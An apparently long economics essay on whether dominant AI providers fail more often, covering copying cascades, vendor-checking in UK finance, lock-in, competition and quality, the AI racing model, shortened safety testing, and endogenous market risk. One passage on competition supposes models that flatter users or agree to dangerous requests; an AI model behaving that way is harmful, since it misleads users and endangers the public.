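The first company follows its test and chooses, say, A. If the second company's test also favours A, it chooses A too. The third company then chooses A even if its own test favours B, because the two earlier choices outweigh its one test. Every later company is in the same position and does the same. If the second company's test had favoured B, it would have chosen B, the two choices would have cancelled out, and the third company would have followed its own test, as the first did.

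Both companies in a pair get the right result 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and the wrong result 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the other 42% of cases they disagree and the process restarts. So the chance that everyone settles on the worse provider is:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

On average, the copying begins after three or four companies have chosen. The thousandth customer's choice then adds no evidence, although a list of a thousand customers looks convincing. If the first 100 companies had published their test results, the majority result would almost never have been wrong.

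Copying doesn't make either provider less reliable, and in this example it lowers the average customer's risk. Suppose the better provider has a serious fault in 1% of months and the worse one in 2%. If every company followed its own test, 30% would choose the worse provider, and the average customer would face a fault rate of 1.3%. With copying, the average is about 1.16%, but 15.5% of the time all the customers end up with the worse provider. The example also gives a reason to doubt that a large provider must be reliable, since its size may result from two early tests.

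Cascades of this kind are fragile. If two companies have chosen A, a trade magazine can stop the copying by publishing a test that favours B and is as accurate as a company's own. A company whose own test also favours B then has two results on each side, so it goes by its own test again. Customers of AI providers can see leaderboards, outage records and their own bills, so a bad choice of provider should not last long. Claude's rapid gain in web visits in 2026 suggests that customers do reconsider.

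A cascade in which adopters rely on each other's testing would be harder to break. A bank that sees ten others using a model may assume they tested it thoroughly and cut its own tests short. Its adoption then reassures the next bank. A hidden fault gives no public sign until it does harm, so nothing corrects the assumption before then.

### Whether more users find more faults

Programmers have long argued that popular software is safer because more people look at it. If each user has a fixed 1% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that all N users miss it is 0.99^N, which is 90% for ten users and 0.004% for 1,000. On this assumption a dominant provider has a large advantage, because its μ rises with every new customer.

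The assumption fails if checking is expensive and each user can leave it to someone else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose one check is enough to protect everybody. It costs the person who does it c, and if nobody checks, the fault costs each user v. In the equilibrium where all users behave alike, each is indifferent between checking and not checking. Checking costs c for certain. Not checking costs v only if none of the other N − 1 users checks. If q is the chance that a given user doesn't check, then:

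c = v × q^(N−1)

So q = (c/v)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody checks is q^N, or (c/v)^(N/(N−1)). The table assumes that a check costs a tenth of what the fault would cost each user.

| Users | Chance that a given user checks | Chance that nobody checks | Chance that nobody notices, at a fixed 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 90% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 37% |
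| 1,000 | 0.23% | 10% | 0.004% |

As the number of users grows, each one checks so much less often that the group becomes slightly less likely to catch the fault. The chance that nobody checks rises toward 10% but never exceeds it.

The fixed chance fits faults that people come across while working, such as code that doesn't run or a refusal to answer a harmless question. A large provider should hear about these sooner. The volunteer's dilemma fits faults that only a deliberate search will expose. If a model marks down job applicants with foreign names, each rejection looks ordinary on its own. An employer would have to run thousands of matched applications to see the pattern, and would rather another employer paid for the test.

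Heartbleed was a fault of this second type. In April 2014 researchers at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon separately found the flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption program that a large share of the world's websites relied on. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. Anyone could have inspected the code, but the flaw had been in released versions for two years. Popularity didn't guarantee that anyone would look, although a less popular program might have kept such a flaw longer.

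The volunteer's dilemma is nonetheless a poor argument that dominance raises the failure rate. Most of the effect has already happened by the time a provider has 100 customers, and even minor AI providers have more than that. Growth from 1,000 customers to a million would raise the chance that nobody checks by about 0.02 percentage points. Customers also differ. A bank that could lose a thousand times the cost of a check has good reason to run one whatever others do, and a leading provider is more likely to have such a bank among its customers. Academics and journalists also prefer to test models that their readers have heard of. (They may use other AI models to help, which miss the faults that they share with the model under test.)

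The dilemma's other weak point is its assumption that one customer's discovery of a fault protects all the others. A company that finds a fault may tell nobody, to avoid embarrassment or keep an advantage. Each customer then has to run its own checks or go without them.

### What British financial firms know about their suppliers

Banks and insurers have more reason than most to check what they buy, and regulators ask them about those checks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire.

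Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought from others, compared with 77% for the systems they built themselves. For bought systems, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's own documents and promises. Bought systems made up 39% of the AI systems firms reported and 53% of those they rated most important to the business, up from 35% two years earlier. Firms are therefore using bought systems for more of their most important work, though few know those systems well.

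Nearly all the firms had rules for AI, but fewer routinely checked it for faults. DIGIT reports that 94% of those completing the full survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards. About half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and about half reported reviewing them periodically. Part of this gap is beyond the firms' control. Wraight reports that 54% had difficulty applying their usual methods of managing model risk to vendors' models, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on buying AI.

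Firms' knowledge was already shallow in the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In that survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because of third-party models, and 34% said they understood it completely. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Firms may have come to depend more on a few suppliers and to rely more on their word over the same period, but the regulators warn that each survey had different respondents and a different scope.

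The survey also compares bought systems with those built in-house, but testing the claim about dominance requires comparing large suppliers with small ones. A bank might accept a certificate from Google without question but send inspectors to a start-up, or it might know nothing about either supplier. The European Systemic Risk Board's concern about excessive trust in AI, covered in a later section, raises the same difficulty.

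Even so, reliance on vendors' documents matters, because customers who rely on the same document share a single check. Suppose 100 banks use a model with a hidden fault, and each bank that runs its own test has a 5% chance of finding it. If all 100 test independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.6%. If 81 of them instead rely on the vendor's report, which has a 50% chance of revealing the fault, and the other 19 run their own tests, the chance of missing it rises to about 19% (0.5 × 0.95¹⁹).

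A small vendor's customers would miss the fault more often at the same level of reliance. If it has ten customers, of whom eight read the report and two run tests, they miss the fault about 45% of the time. The large vendor's customers would do worse than that only if fewer than two of the 100 ran tests. Borrowed trust could in principle reduce testing that much, but the British figures are far from that level.

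A bank's tests of an AI model also go out of date when the provider updates the model. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of firms' limited control over vendors' updates, which often arrive at short notice. Members of the consortium, which advises the Bank on AI, saw this as a possible source of correlated risk. If a bank needs three months to test a model and the provider changes it every two, the bank never finishes testing the version it is using. It could ask the provider to keep the old version available until the tests are done. The provider has more reason to agree if it thinks the bank might otherwise leave.

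## Lock-in, competition and the incentive to be reliable

A customer's threat to leave puts pressure on a provider only if leaving is practical. Vipra and Korinek argued that customers without an alternative can't make a dominant provider keep up its quality. Customers are locked in when leaving is so difficult or expensive that they stay despite bad service. Lock-in can have the same effect even when alternatives exist, because the provider loses little business when it fails.

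Easy switching may strengthen the opposite effect they described, in which competing companies rush products out. The failures considered here are outages and serious faults in a model's behaviour, because a provider can make both rarer with enough money or time.

### What it costs to leave an AI provider

Moving to a rival takes more than sending requests to a new address. Several things hold a customer in place:

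- **Prompts and tools.** A prompt is the written instruction that a program sends to a model. Engineers adjust the wording until one particular model behaves as they want, and another model may respond differently to the same words. Providers also use their own formats for letting a model operate outside programs, so according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) customers who move have to write adapters.
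- **Stored memory.** Some providers keep a customer's past conversations and documents on their own servers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists this history among the things that don't easily travel.
- **Contracts.** The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (2026) reports experts' advice to agree on exit terms before starting, including how the customer gets its data back and how much notice it receives before a model is withdrawn. A customer that leaves this until it wants to go has little to bargain with.
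- **Staff habits.** Employees learn what one model does well and how to phrase requests to it.
- **Retesting.** A bank that took three months to test its first model will probably need about as long for the second, and it may have built its test cases around the first one's behaviour.

Some software makes it easier to switch providers. An engineer using a gateway or router such as LiteLLM can change models by editing one line. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside tools, saves customers from rebuilding each connection. Other obstacles remain, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that leaving can become harder even while prices fall, because the provider holds more of the customer's data.

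*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In October 2026, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless.

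The question covered any replacement, including a newer model from the same provider, so customers who stay also have to make changes. Suppose a provider retires a model, and a customer needs five weeks to adapt to its successor or seven weeks to adapt to a rival's model. Only the extra two weeks discourage the customer from switching to the rival. Lock-in is therefore weakest when a provider retires a model, and a provider that frequently retires models gives its customers regular chances to leave.

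### How often firms switch or use several providers

Executives seem to underestimate how hard it is to switch AI vendors. Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, surveyed 542 US executives. According to Pipeline's *Zapier Survey Finds Nearly 3 in 4 Enterprises Would Face Disruption*, 89% thought they could switch within a month, but 58% of those who had tried said the switch had failed or been harder than expected. IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) reports that 91% of the executives it surveyed did not fully understand their companies' AI dependencies. Both companies sell products to firms that worry about lock-in, so their surveys may overstate the problem.

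Many large firms now use several providers at once. Dataiku, another software vendor, found that 81% of 600 chief information officers expected to rely on at least two in 2026. The venture-capital firm a16z cites data on about 1,000 companies, where around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. Those shares total 140%, so at least 40% of the companies must have used both.

SaaStr, a site about the software business, reports a survey of about 500 firms by Enterprise Technology Research. The share of firms using Claude rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026. The share using OpenAI fell only from a peak of 62% to 56%, so most of Claude's new customers seem to have added it without dropping OpenAI.

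A company can use two providers without being able to move work between them. If it writes code with Claude and drafts letters with ChatGPT, for example, it may be locked in to each provider for that task. In Zapier's survey, 44% of firms used several vendors specifically to spread risk, and 42% had contingency plans for events such as a price change.

Switching is easier on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many companies' models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps there commonly use several models at once, and that a new model's use grows quickly and settles within weeks. Yet between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well.

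*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats that price gap as evidence of switching costs. But switching on OpenRouter takes almost no effort, so the gap more likely means that customers will pay a lot for the last tenth of performance. If so, being able to leave easily gives customers leverage over a provider only when a rival offers something as good.

Consumers can leave more easily than businesses, as many did in March 2026 when they moved from ChatGPT to Claude.

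### What a failure costs the provider

A provider has a financial reason to prevent a failure when:

reduction in the chance of failure × customers × share who would leave × value of each customer > cost of prevention

Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers worth $100 each, and spending $3,000 would cut its chance of failure from 10% to 5%. If 80% of its customers would leave after a failure, the failure would cost it $80,000. Cutting the chance by five percentage points saves $4,000 on average, so the firm spends the money. If only 20% would leave, the same cut saves $1,000 on average, so the firm doesn't spend the money.

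| Customers | Share who would leave | Loss if it fails | Average saving from prevention | Does it spend $3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | $80,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 20% | $20,000 | $1,000 | No |
| 10,000 | 20% | $200,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

Lock-in weakens a provider's incentive to prevent failures, while size strengthens it. With these figures, the firm spends the money whenever a failure would drive away more than 600 customers, which is 60% of 1,000 customers but only 6% of 10,000. A provider that grows tenfold will still pay for prevention unless its growth also makes customers very reluctant to leave. Customers might be that reluctant, since the leader's rivals may lack the capacity to serve them.

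The advantage of size depends on prevention costing $3,000 however many customers a provider has. This is roughly true of testing a model before release, because one round of tests protects every customer, but spare data-centre capacity has to grow in proportion to customers' use. If prevention costs $3 per customer, the firm with 10,000 customers would have to spend $30,000 to save $10,000, so it wouldn't spend the money. Lock-in should therefore weaken a large provider's protection against outages more than its testing.

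Customers also have to notice a failure before they leave over it. If 80% would leave but only a quarter of them ever discover the fault, 20% leave, and the firm has no more reason to prevent it than if its customers were locked in. A contract can make up for either lock-in or unnoticed failures. If the firm with 1,000 customers, 20% of whom would leave, also owed every customer a $50 refund after a failure, prevention would save another $2,500 on average. The total saving of $3,500 would be enough for the firm to pay for prevention. Refunds work only for failures that someone can prove, so they work better for outages than for subtle errors.

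### Late flights and empty shelves

AI is too young an industry for a good test of this argument, but economists have tested it in other industries. Mazzeo (2003), in *Competition and Service Quality in the U.S. Airline Industry*, analysed 769,782 flights by ten airlines between 50 US airports in January, April and July 2000. He compared routes where only one airline flew non-stop with routes where two or more did, controlling for weather, congestion, time of day, and the average punctuality of each airline and airport.

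The average flight was 10.7 minutes late, and flights on routes with a single airline arrived 1.35 minutes later than similar flights on competitive routes. They were also 1% to 2% more likely to be at least 15 minutes late. The effect is small compared with that of a thunderstorm, which added more than 12 minutes. The effect was larger at hubs, the airports where an airline's passengers change planes, if the airline also had competitive routes from there. This is consistent with an airline that is short of a plane or a crew member taking one from a route where passengers have no alternative.

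Mazzeo compared each airline with itself on different routes, so his result can't arise merely because reliable companies grow large. But his data leave out cancelled flights, and single-airline routes may differ from others in ways he didn't measure.

Another of his results supports the opposite argument, that a dominant firm takes care when it bears the loss itself. Other things equal, flights into an airline's own hub arrived about 3.7 minutes less late than its other flights. When a flight into the hub is late, the airline has to rebook the passengers who miss their connections.

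*Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) examines how often US supermarkets ran out of products between 1988 and 2004, using the records behind the Consumer Price Index. Stores facing more intense competition ran out less often. Competition from Walmart cut shortages at large chains by about a third, which Matsa attributes to the risk that customers will switch stores. An empty shelf is a good analogy for an outage because the shopper notices at once and may have another shop nearby.

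### When competition makes service worse

Prince and Simon found the reverse for airlines. In *Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?*, they studied what happened when Southwest Airlines, a low-fare and punctual carrier, began flying routes that other airlines already served. The existing airlines became less punctual, even when Southwest only threatened to enter. In the first year after Southwest's entry, the share of their flights that arrived at least 15 minutes late rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points (Dawn 2014).

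Prince and Simon suggest that the airlines may have cut costs to prepare for a price war, or may have stopped trying to compete on punctuality. But Gil and Kim, who studied seven airlines in 7,762 markets, found that existing airlines improved when they faced new low-cost rivals, according to Smith School of Business' *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies*.

Price competition can make providers less reliable when customers can compare prices more easily than service. Ater and Orlov (2012) examined US flights from 1997 to 2007, when passengers were moving from travel agents to websites where price mattered most. Flight delays increased as more passengers gained internet access. Customers who choose an AI model by price and leaderboard score may likewise reward providers for cutting spending on reliability, which neither figure reflects.

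Competition does the clearest harm when customers want the fault. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private garages in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, and a garage could keep a customer's repair business by passing a car that should have failed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, each extra competitor led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

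Competition is the most likely cause of the leniency, for two reasons. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Lock-in made the tests more honest here, because a garage could fail a loyal customer's car without losing the customer.

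Competition could also do harm in AI if users prefer a model that flatters them or agrees to dangerous requests. A provider whose users can't easily leave is freer to displease them. A hospital that needs correct drug doses wants the same thing as the public, so competition should help as long as the hospital can detect errors. Competition is most likely to do harm where customers benefit from a fault or can't see it.

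### The racing model

When preventing failures takes time instead of money, customers' freedom to leave can also discourage prevention, because they may leave over a delay as well as a failure. For the firm with 1,000 customers, 80% of whom would leave after a failure, better testing still saves $4,000 but now delays a model's release by a month. If 5% of the customers move to a rival that releases first, the delay costs $5,000 and the firm skips the testing. If no rival has a comparable model, the delay costs almost nothing and the firm tests.

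*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known formal version of this concern. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

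A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, it raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against that, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The two effects balance when:

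s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1:

| Teams | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so each gives up less by taking risks. More enmity between teams makes losing worse. When the race depends more on skill (a larger μ), a team gains less by skipping precautions. A team with no rivals cannot be overtaken, so it takes full precautions.

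The danger can increase when all the teams know one another's capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. The strongest team then wins, and it takes precautions equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. It can be completely careful if it is far ahead, but it takes almost no precautions if it is barely ahead. Public leaderboards make the AI industry more like this version of the model.

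When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams still raise the danger if μ is low but can reduce it if μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this version of the model, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Armstrong and colleagues make several assumptions that fit a market for AI services poorly. Their race happens once and has one prize, so no customers punish a careless winner afterwards. Each unit of precaution lowers a team's score by exactly one unit, although some safety work also makes a product better. They also model how many teams are close in capability, not how customers divide among them. A provider could serve most of the market and still have a rival one month behind, and its dominance would then give it no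 extra time to test.

### Whether developers have shortened their testing

The main evidence comes from eight OpenAI staff and outside testers whom the Financial Times interviewed in April 2025. According to TechBriefly (2025), they said OpenAI gave them only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* links the shorter testing to OpenAI's race with competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI.

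The complaint had spread by July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers had days instead of weeks before a release. It adds that testers are also falling behind because larger tests of models' security skills use so much computing power that some are becoming too expensive to build and run.

This is fairly good evidence that outside testers have less time, at least on some models, but weaker evidence that competition is the reason. Developers now release models more often, so each may differ less from the last, and software can run some tests in a day that once took people weeks. The testers' accounts also don't include fault rates. A developer could shorten its tests without releasing worse models if it had learned which tests find the most faults.

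Published records can't settle the matter. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled how long outside testers had access to models before release, and warns that developers disclosed no duration for many of them. Seven days of access before a launch doesn't guarantee seven days of testing either, because testers have to finish in time for the developer to respond. The version they test may also differ from the one released.

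### How to tell the two effects apart

Competition could reduce outages and increase hidden faults at the same time, so a single count of failures might show no change. Researchers would need to count the two separately. If rivalry mainly makes providers serve customers better, outages and obvious errors should become rarer when a close rival appears. If it mainly makes developers rush, testing should get shorter and serious faults should more often be discovered months after release.

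Mazzeo's method of comparing a company with itself would suit a test of the second prediction. For each model, a researcher could record the number of days between a rival's last major release and its own, how long testers had, and how many serious faults people found within six months of release. If a developer's models had less testing and more faults when they came out soon after a rival's, competition would be the likely cause. The comparison would require developers to publish their testing times.

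A business that has built its software around an API usually finds it harder to leave a provider than a chatbot subscriber does. If lock-in led to neglect, APIs should therefore be less reliable than chatbots. But in all the 2026 uptime figures given earlier, OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs had better uptime than their chatbots. This is evidence against a strong effect of lock-in on outages, though the APIs may also do better because businesses are worth more to a provider than most individual subscribers, and because an API has fewer parts that can break.

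A sudden change in how hard it is for customers to leave would be a better test. If a government required providers to hand over stored conversations and documents in a standard format, customers could leave more easily, but rival developers would have no new reason to hurry. If outages then fell at the providers that had held the most customer data, that would be good evidence that lock-in had been making them less reliable.

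## When wide use changes the conditions a model was built for

Even a careful provider can release a model that fails, because it has to test the model before the public uses it. Once many people rely on the model, they may act differently because of it, so that the conditions it was tested under no longer exist. In this section, failure means that a model or method becomes systematically wrong for this reason. Where that happens, p rises directly with s, since the same model could work well at 5% of the market and badly at 90%.

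### Endogenous risk

Within moments of opening to crowds in June 2000, London's Millennium Bridge swayed so violently that some people clung to the side rails. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and in an ordinary crowd these pushes cancel out. But once a gust of wind moved the bridge, everyone shifted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further and made everyone shift again. Danielsson and Shin (2002) report in *Endogenous Risk* that in the engineers' later tests, up to 156 people barely increased the movement, but ten more increased it sharply.

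The engineers had presumably ignored the danger because a thousand people will almost never fall into step by chance. That calculation depends on the walkers being independent, as the 10⁻²⁰ figure depended on the ten providers being independent, but on the bridge the crowd itself created the shared cause.

Danielsson and Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk from shocks that arise or grow inside a system. It appears wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. A roulette player can estimate the odds from past spins because bets don't affect the wheel, but a poker player's odds depend on what the other players do. They argue that banks model risk as if markets worked like roulette. This does little harm when a trader is small or when traders follow different strategies, but it becomes dangerous when a large part of the market follows the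 same one.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a strategy for trading shares, not an insurance policy. According to Bookstaber (2017), in *This Is the End*, the Berkeley finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein developed it commercially. It was meant to limit the losses of pension funds and other large investors while letting them keep most of the gains from a rising market. A computer model calculated how to divide the investor's money between shares and cash at each price. As prices fell, the investor sold shares in steps, so that little remained at risk by the time losses reached the limit.

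Suppose a fund has $100 million in shares and wants to keep at least $90 million. It plans to sell half the shares after a 5% fall and the rest after a 10% fall. If prices fall smoothly by 20%, it ends up with $92.5 million. If they drop by 20% before it can sell anything, it has $80 million. In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, Rubinstein (1988) names two conditions that every such programme needed: low trading costs and prices that move without jumps.

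The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) describes how those conditions broke down. Money under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion. Pension funds that felt protected bought more shares, which helped push prices up. Then, from 14 to 16 October, bad trade figures and a plan to end tax breaks for takeovers set off a fall of about 10% in share prices.

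After a fall of that size, a typical model required the investor to sell more than 20% of the portfolio. A single fund could do this unnoticed. Together, the insured investors should have sold at least $12 billion, but by Friday evening they had sold less than $4 billion. Their models all responded to the same prices, so the investors all had to sell on Monday. Other traders could work this out, and some sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

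On Monday 19 October, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index. Three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. The futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, so traders who profit from such gaps bought futures and sold shares, which pushed share prices down too. The Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. The task force concluded that insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", because each had counted on the same buyers, who could not buy everything the insurers wanted to sell.

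Danielsson and Shin estimate that the insured money was about 3% of the market's value. A method with a tiny market share can therefore change its surroundings if its users all act at the same moment. An AI model that advises 3% of investors could likewise change its surroundings more than one that drafts 60% of office emails.

*Counterperformativity*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and the literary theorist Alice Bamford, is named for cases where using a model undermines its assumptions. Their prime example is the 1987 crash. According to Carlson's *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007), the Wall Street Journal reported a week before the crash that critics feared the method "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

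### Doubts about the Brady account

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates futures, argued that a spiral of insurers' sales and falling prices could explain at most a brief, limited adjustment between futures and share prices, which resulted from the wider fall and did not cause it. The task force attributed over 40% of the day's futures sales to insurers, while *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* gives 12% to 24%. Most of the difference seems to arise because the task force left out market makers, the professional traders who buy and sell all day. Its count of 34,500 contracts sold by insurers is 21% of the 162,000 contracts traded that day.

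Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national stock markets lost more than 20% that month. The American loss was the fifth smallest in local currency, and in simple comparisons, countries with computer-directed trading did better than others. Portfolio insurance therefore can't explain the size of the worldwide fall, but it could still explain why so much of the American fall happened in one day.

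Another objection is that the sellers might have sold anyway. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) reports a survey of institutional investors in which 5.5% said they used portfolio insurance, but 10.2% had some policy of selling after a loss. Shiller regards portfolio insurance as a more formal version of that old habit, but he thinks the publicity around it may have encouraged more people to sell this way.

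The best evidence for the task force's view comes from the next day. At 12:15 on Tuesday the futures exchange in Chicago suspended trading, which shut out most of the insurers, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The task force also gives other reasons for the rise, such as the disappearance of alarming futures prices from traders' screens.

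The method performed worse than its sellers had promised but did not collapse. Rubinstein, who had an interest in defending it, says most programmes kept their clients above the guaranteed minimum, though many did worse than expected. The sudden drop in prices would have hurt a fund even if no other fund had used the method. Popularity contributed to the shortfall only to the extent that the insurers' own sales made the drop worse, which seems likely for futures but remains disputed for the market as a whole.

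### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Popularity harmed another group of investors more gradually, before a sudden crisis exposed the damage. Quantitative funds use computer models to choose shares. Many were market-neutral, which means they bought some shares and bet an equal sum on others falling, so a general rise or fall in the market should have hardly affected them. From 7 to 9 August 2007, many of them suffered their worst losses ever, although the stock market rose on the first two days.

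The funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best. Its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, partly because more money was invested in similar strategies. By 2007, a fund needed about $9 of positions for each dollar of its own capital to earn what it had earned with $2 in 1998. Khandani and Lo assumed $8 when they estimated what a typical fund would have lost.

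| August 2007 | Simulated return without extra borrowing | With $8 of positions per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to raise cash quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments, and closed their positions in shares. Their sales pushed down the shares that similar funds owned, and their purchases pushed up the shares that those funds had bet against. The other funds, which had borrowed heavily, reached their loss limits and had to close their positions too, which deepened everyone's losses. By Thursday evening the version of the strategy that used borrowed money had lost just over a quarter of its value. A fund that held on until Friday would have lost only a few per cent over the week, so the strategy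 failed mainly for funds that had to close their positions before then.

The funds resembled one another partly because they had studied the same historical data. Many also used risk software from the same few vendors, which gave them similar holdings. This shared software is the closest parallel in either case to reliance on a dominant AI provider.

The simulation also offers a rough comparison between narrow and wide use. In August 1998 a crisis in the bond market forced funds to sell, but the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. Khandani and Lo think this was because there was less money in such strategies then, less borrowing, and fewer firms that traded both bonds and shares. Comparing two dates can't show which of these causes mattered, and they call their whole account tentative. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to trace the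 first forced sales to 1 and 6 August 2007. They also added a cause, the withdrawal from 8 August of traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell.

### When retraining settles and when it doesn't

A provider can respond to changed conditions by retraining its model on new data, but the new model will change conditions again. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this process settles. They call a prediction performative if making it affects the outcome.

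Suppose a back road takes 30 minutes whenever a navigation app forecasts 30. If the app forecasts 20, drivers crowd onto the road and it takes longer. If every driver used the app, each minute the forecast fell below 30 would add k = 1.25 minutes to the journey. If only a share s of drivers use the app, each minute adds s × k minutes.

At a 50% share, if the app forecasts 20 minutes, the journey takes 36.25 minutes. The app retrains on that result and forecasts 36.25 minutes, so drivers avoid the road and the journey takes about 26 minutes. Each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from 30 minutes by 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, so the distance shrinks. At a 90% share, the multiplier is 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, so the distance grows.

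| Retrainings | Error at 50% share | Error at 80% share | Error at 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| 1 | 6.3 min | 10 min | 11.3 min |
| 2 | 3.9 min | 10 min | 12.7 min |
| 4 | 1.5 min | 10 min | 16.0 min |
| 6 | 0.6 min | 10 min | 20.3 min |

The errors shrink when the app's share is below 1/k, here 80%, and grow when it is above that. If k is below 1, they shrink even when everyone uses the app. A small rival that learns from the same traffic would make the same errors, so comparing the two apps would not show that the leader's size had caused them.

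The general theorem covers models with many parameters. It requires repeated retraining on the latest data, and a single settled model exists if:

ε < γ/β

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit.
- γ measures how steeply the model's training error rises as the model moves away from its best fit.
- β measures how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the model during training.

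A change of one unit in the model shifts the data by at most ε, which shifts the next model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is less than one, each change is smaller than the last. In the navigation example, γ and β are equal and ε is s × k, so the condition becomes s × k < 1. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) describes the condition as necessary and sufficient. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the assumptions fails. Foundation models don't satisfy the assumption about γ, so for them the theorem shows which factors matter but doesn't predict whether retraining will settle.

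A settled model may also be a poor one, because although it is the best fit to the data it causes, another model might cause data that are easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives mathematical examples in which the only settled model has the largest error of any model. It also cites a limit of 2Lε/γ on the distance between the settled model and the best one, where L measures how fast the error changes as the data shift. If ε is proportional to market share, doubling the share doubles the limit.

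A dominant provider can sometimes correct for its own influence. If the navigation app at 90% moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest journey time, its error falls from 10 minutes to 0.6 after one retraining. This works because drivers' reactions move the journey time in the opposite direction to the forecast. Each halfway step still increases the error by about 6% when people's reactions confirm the forecast, as when a predicted fall in prices makes investors sell. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves a similar result, that retraining in small steps can fail to settle once ε reaches γ/β.

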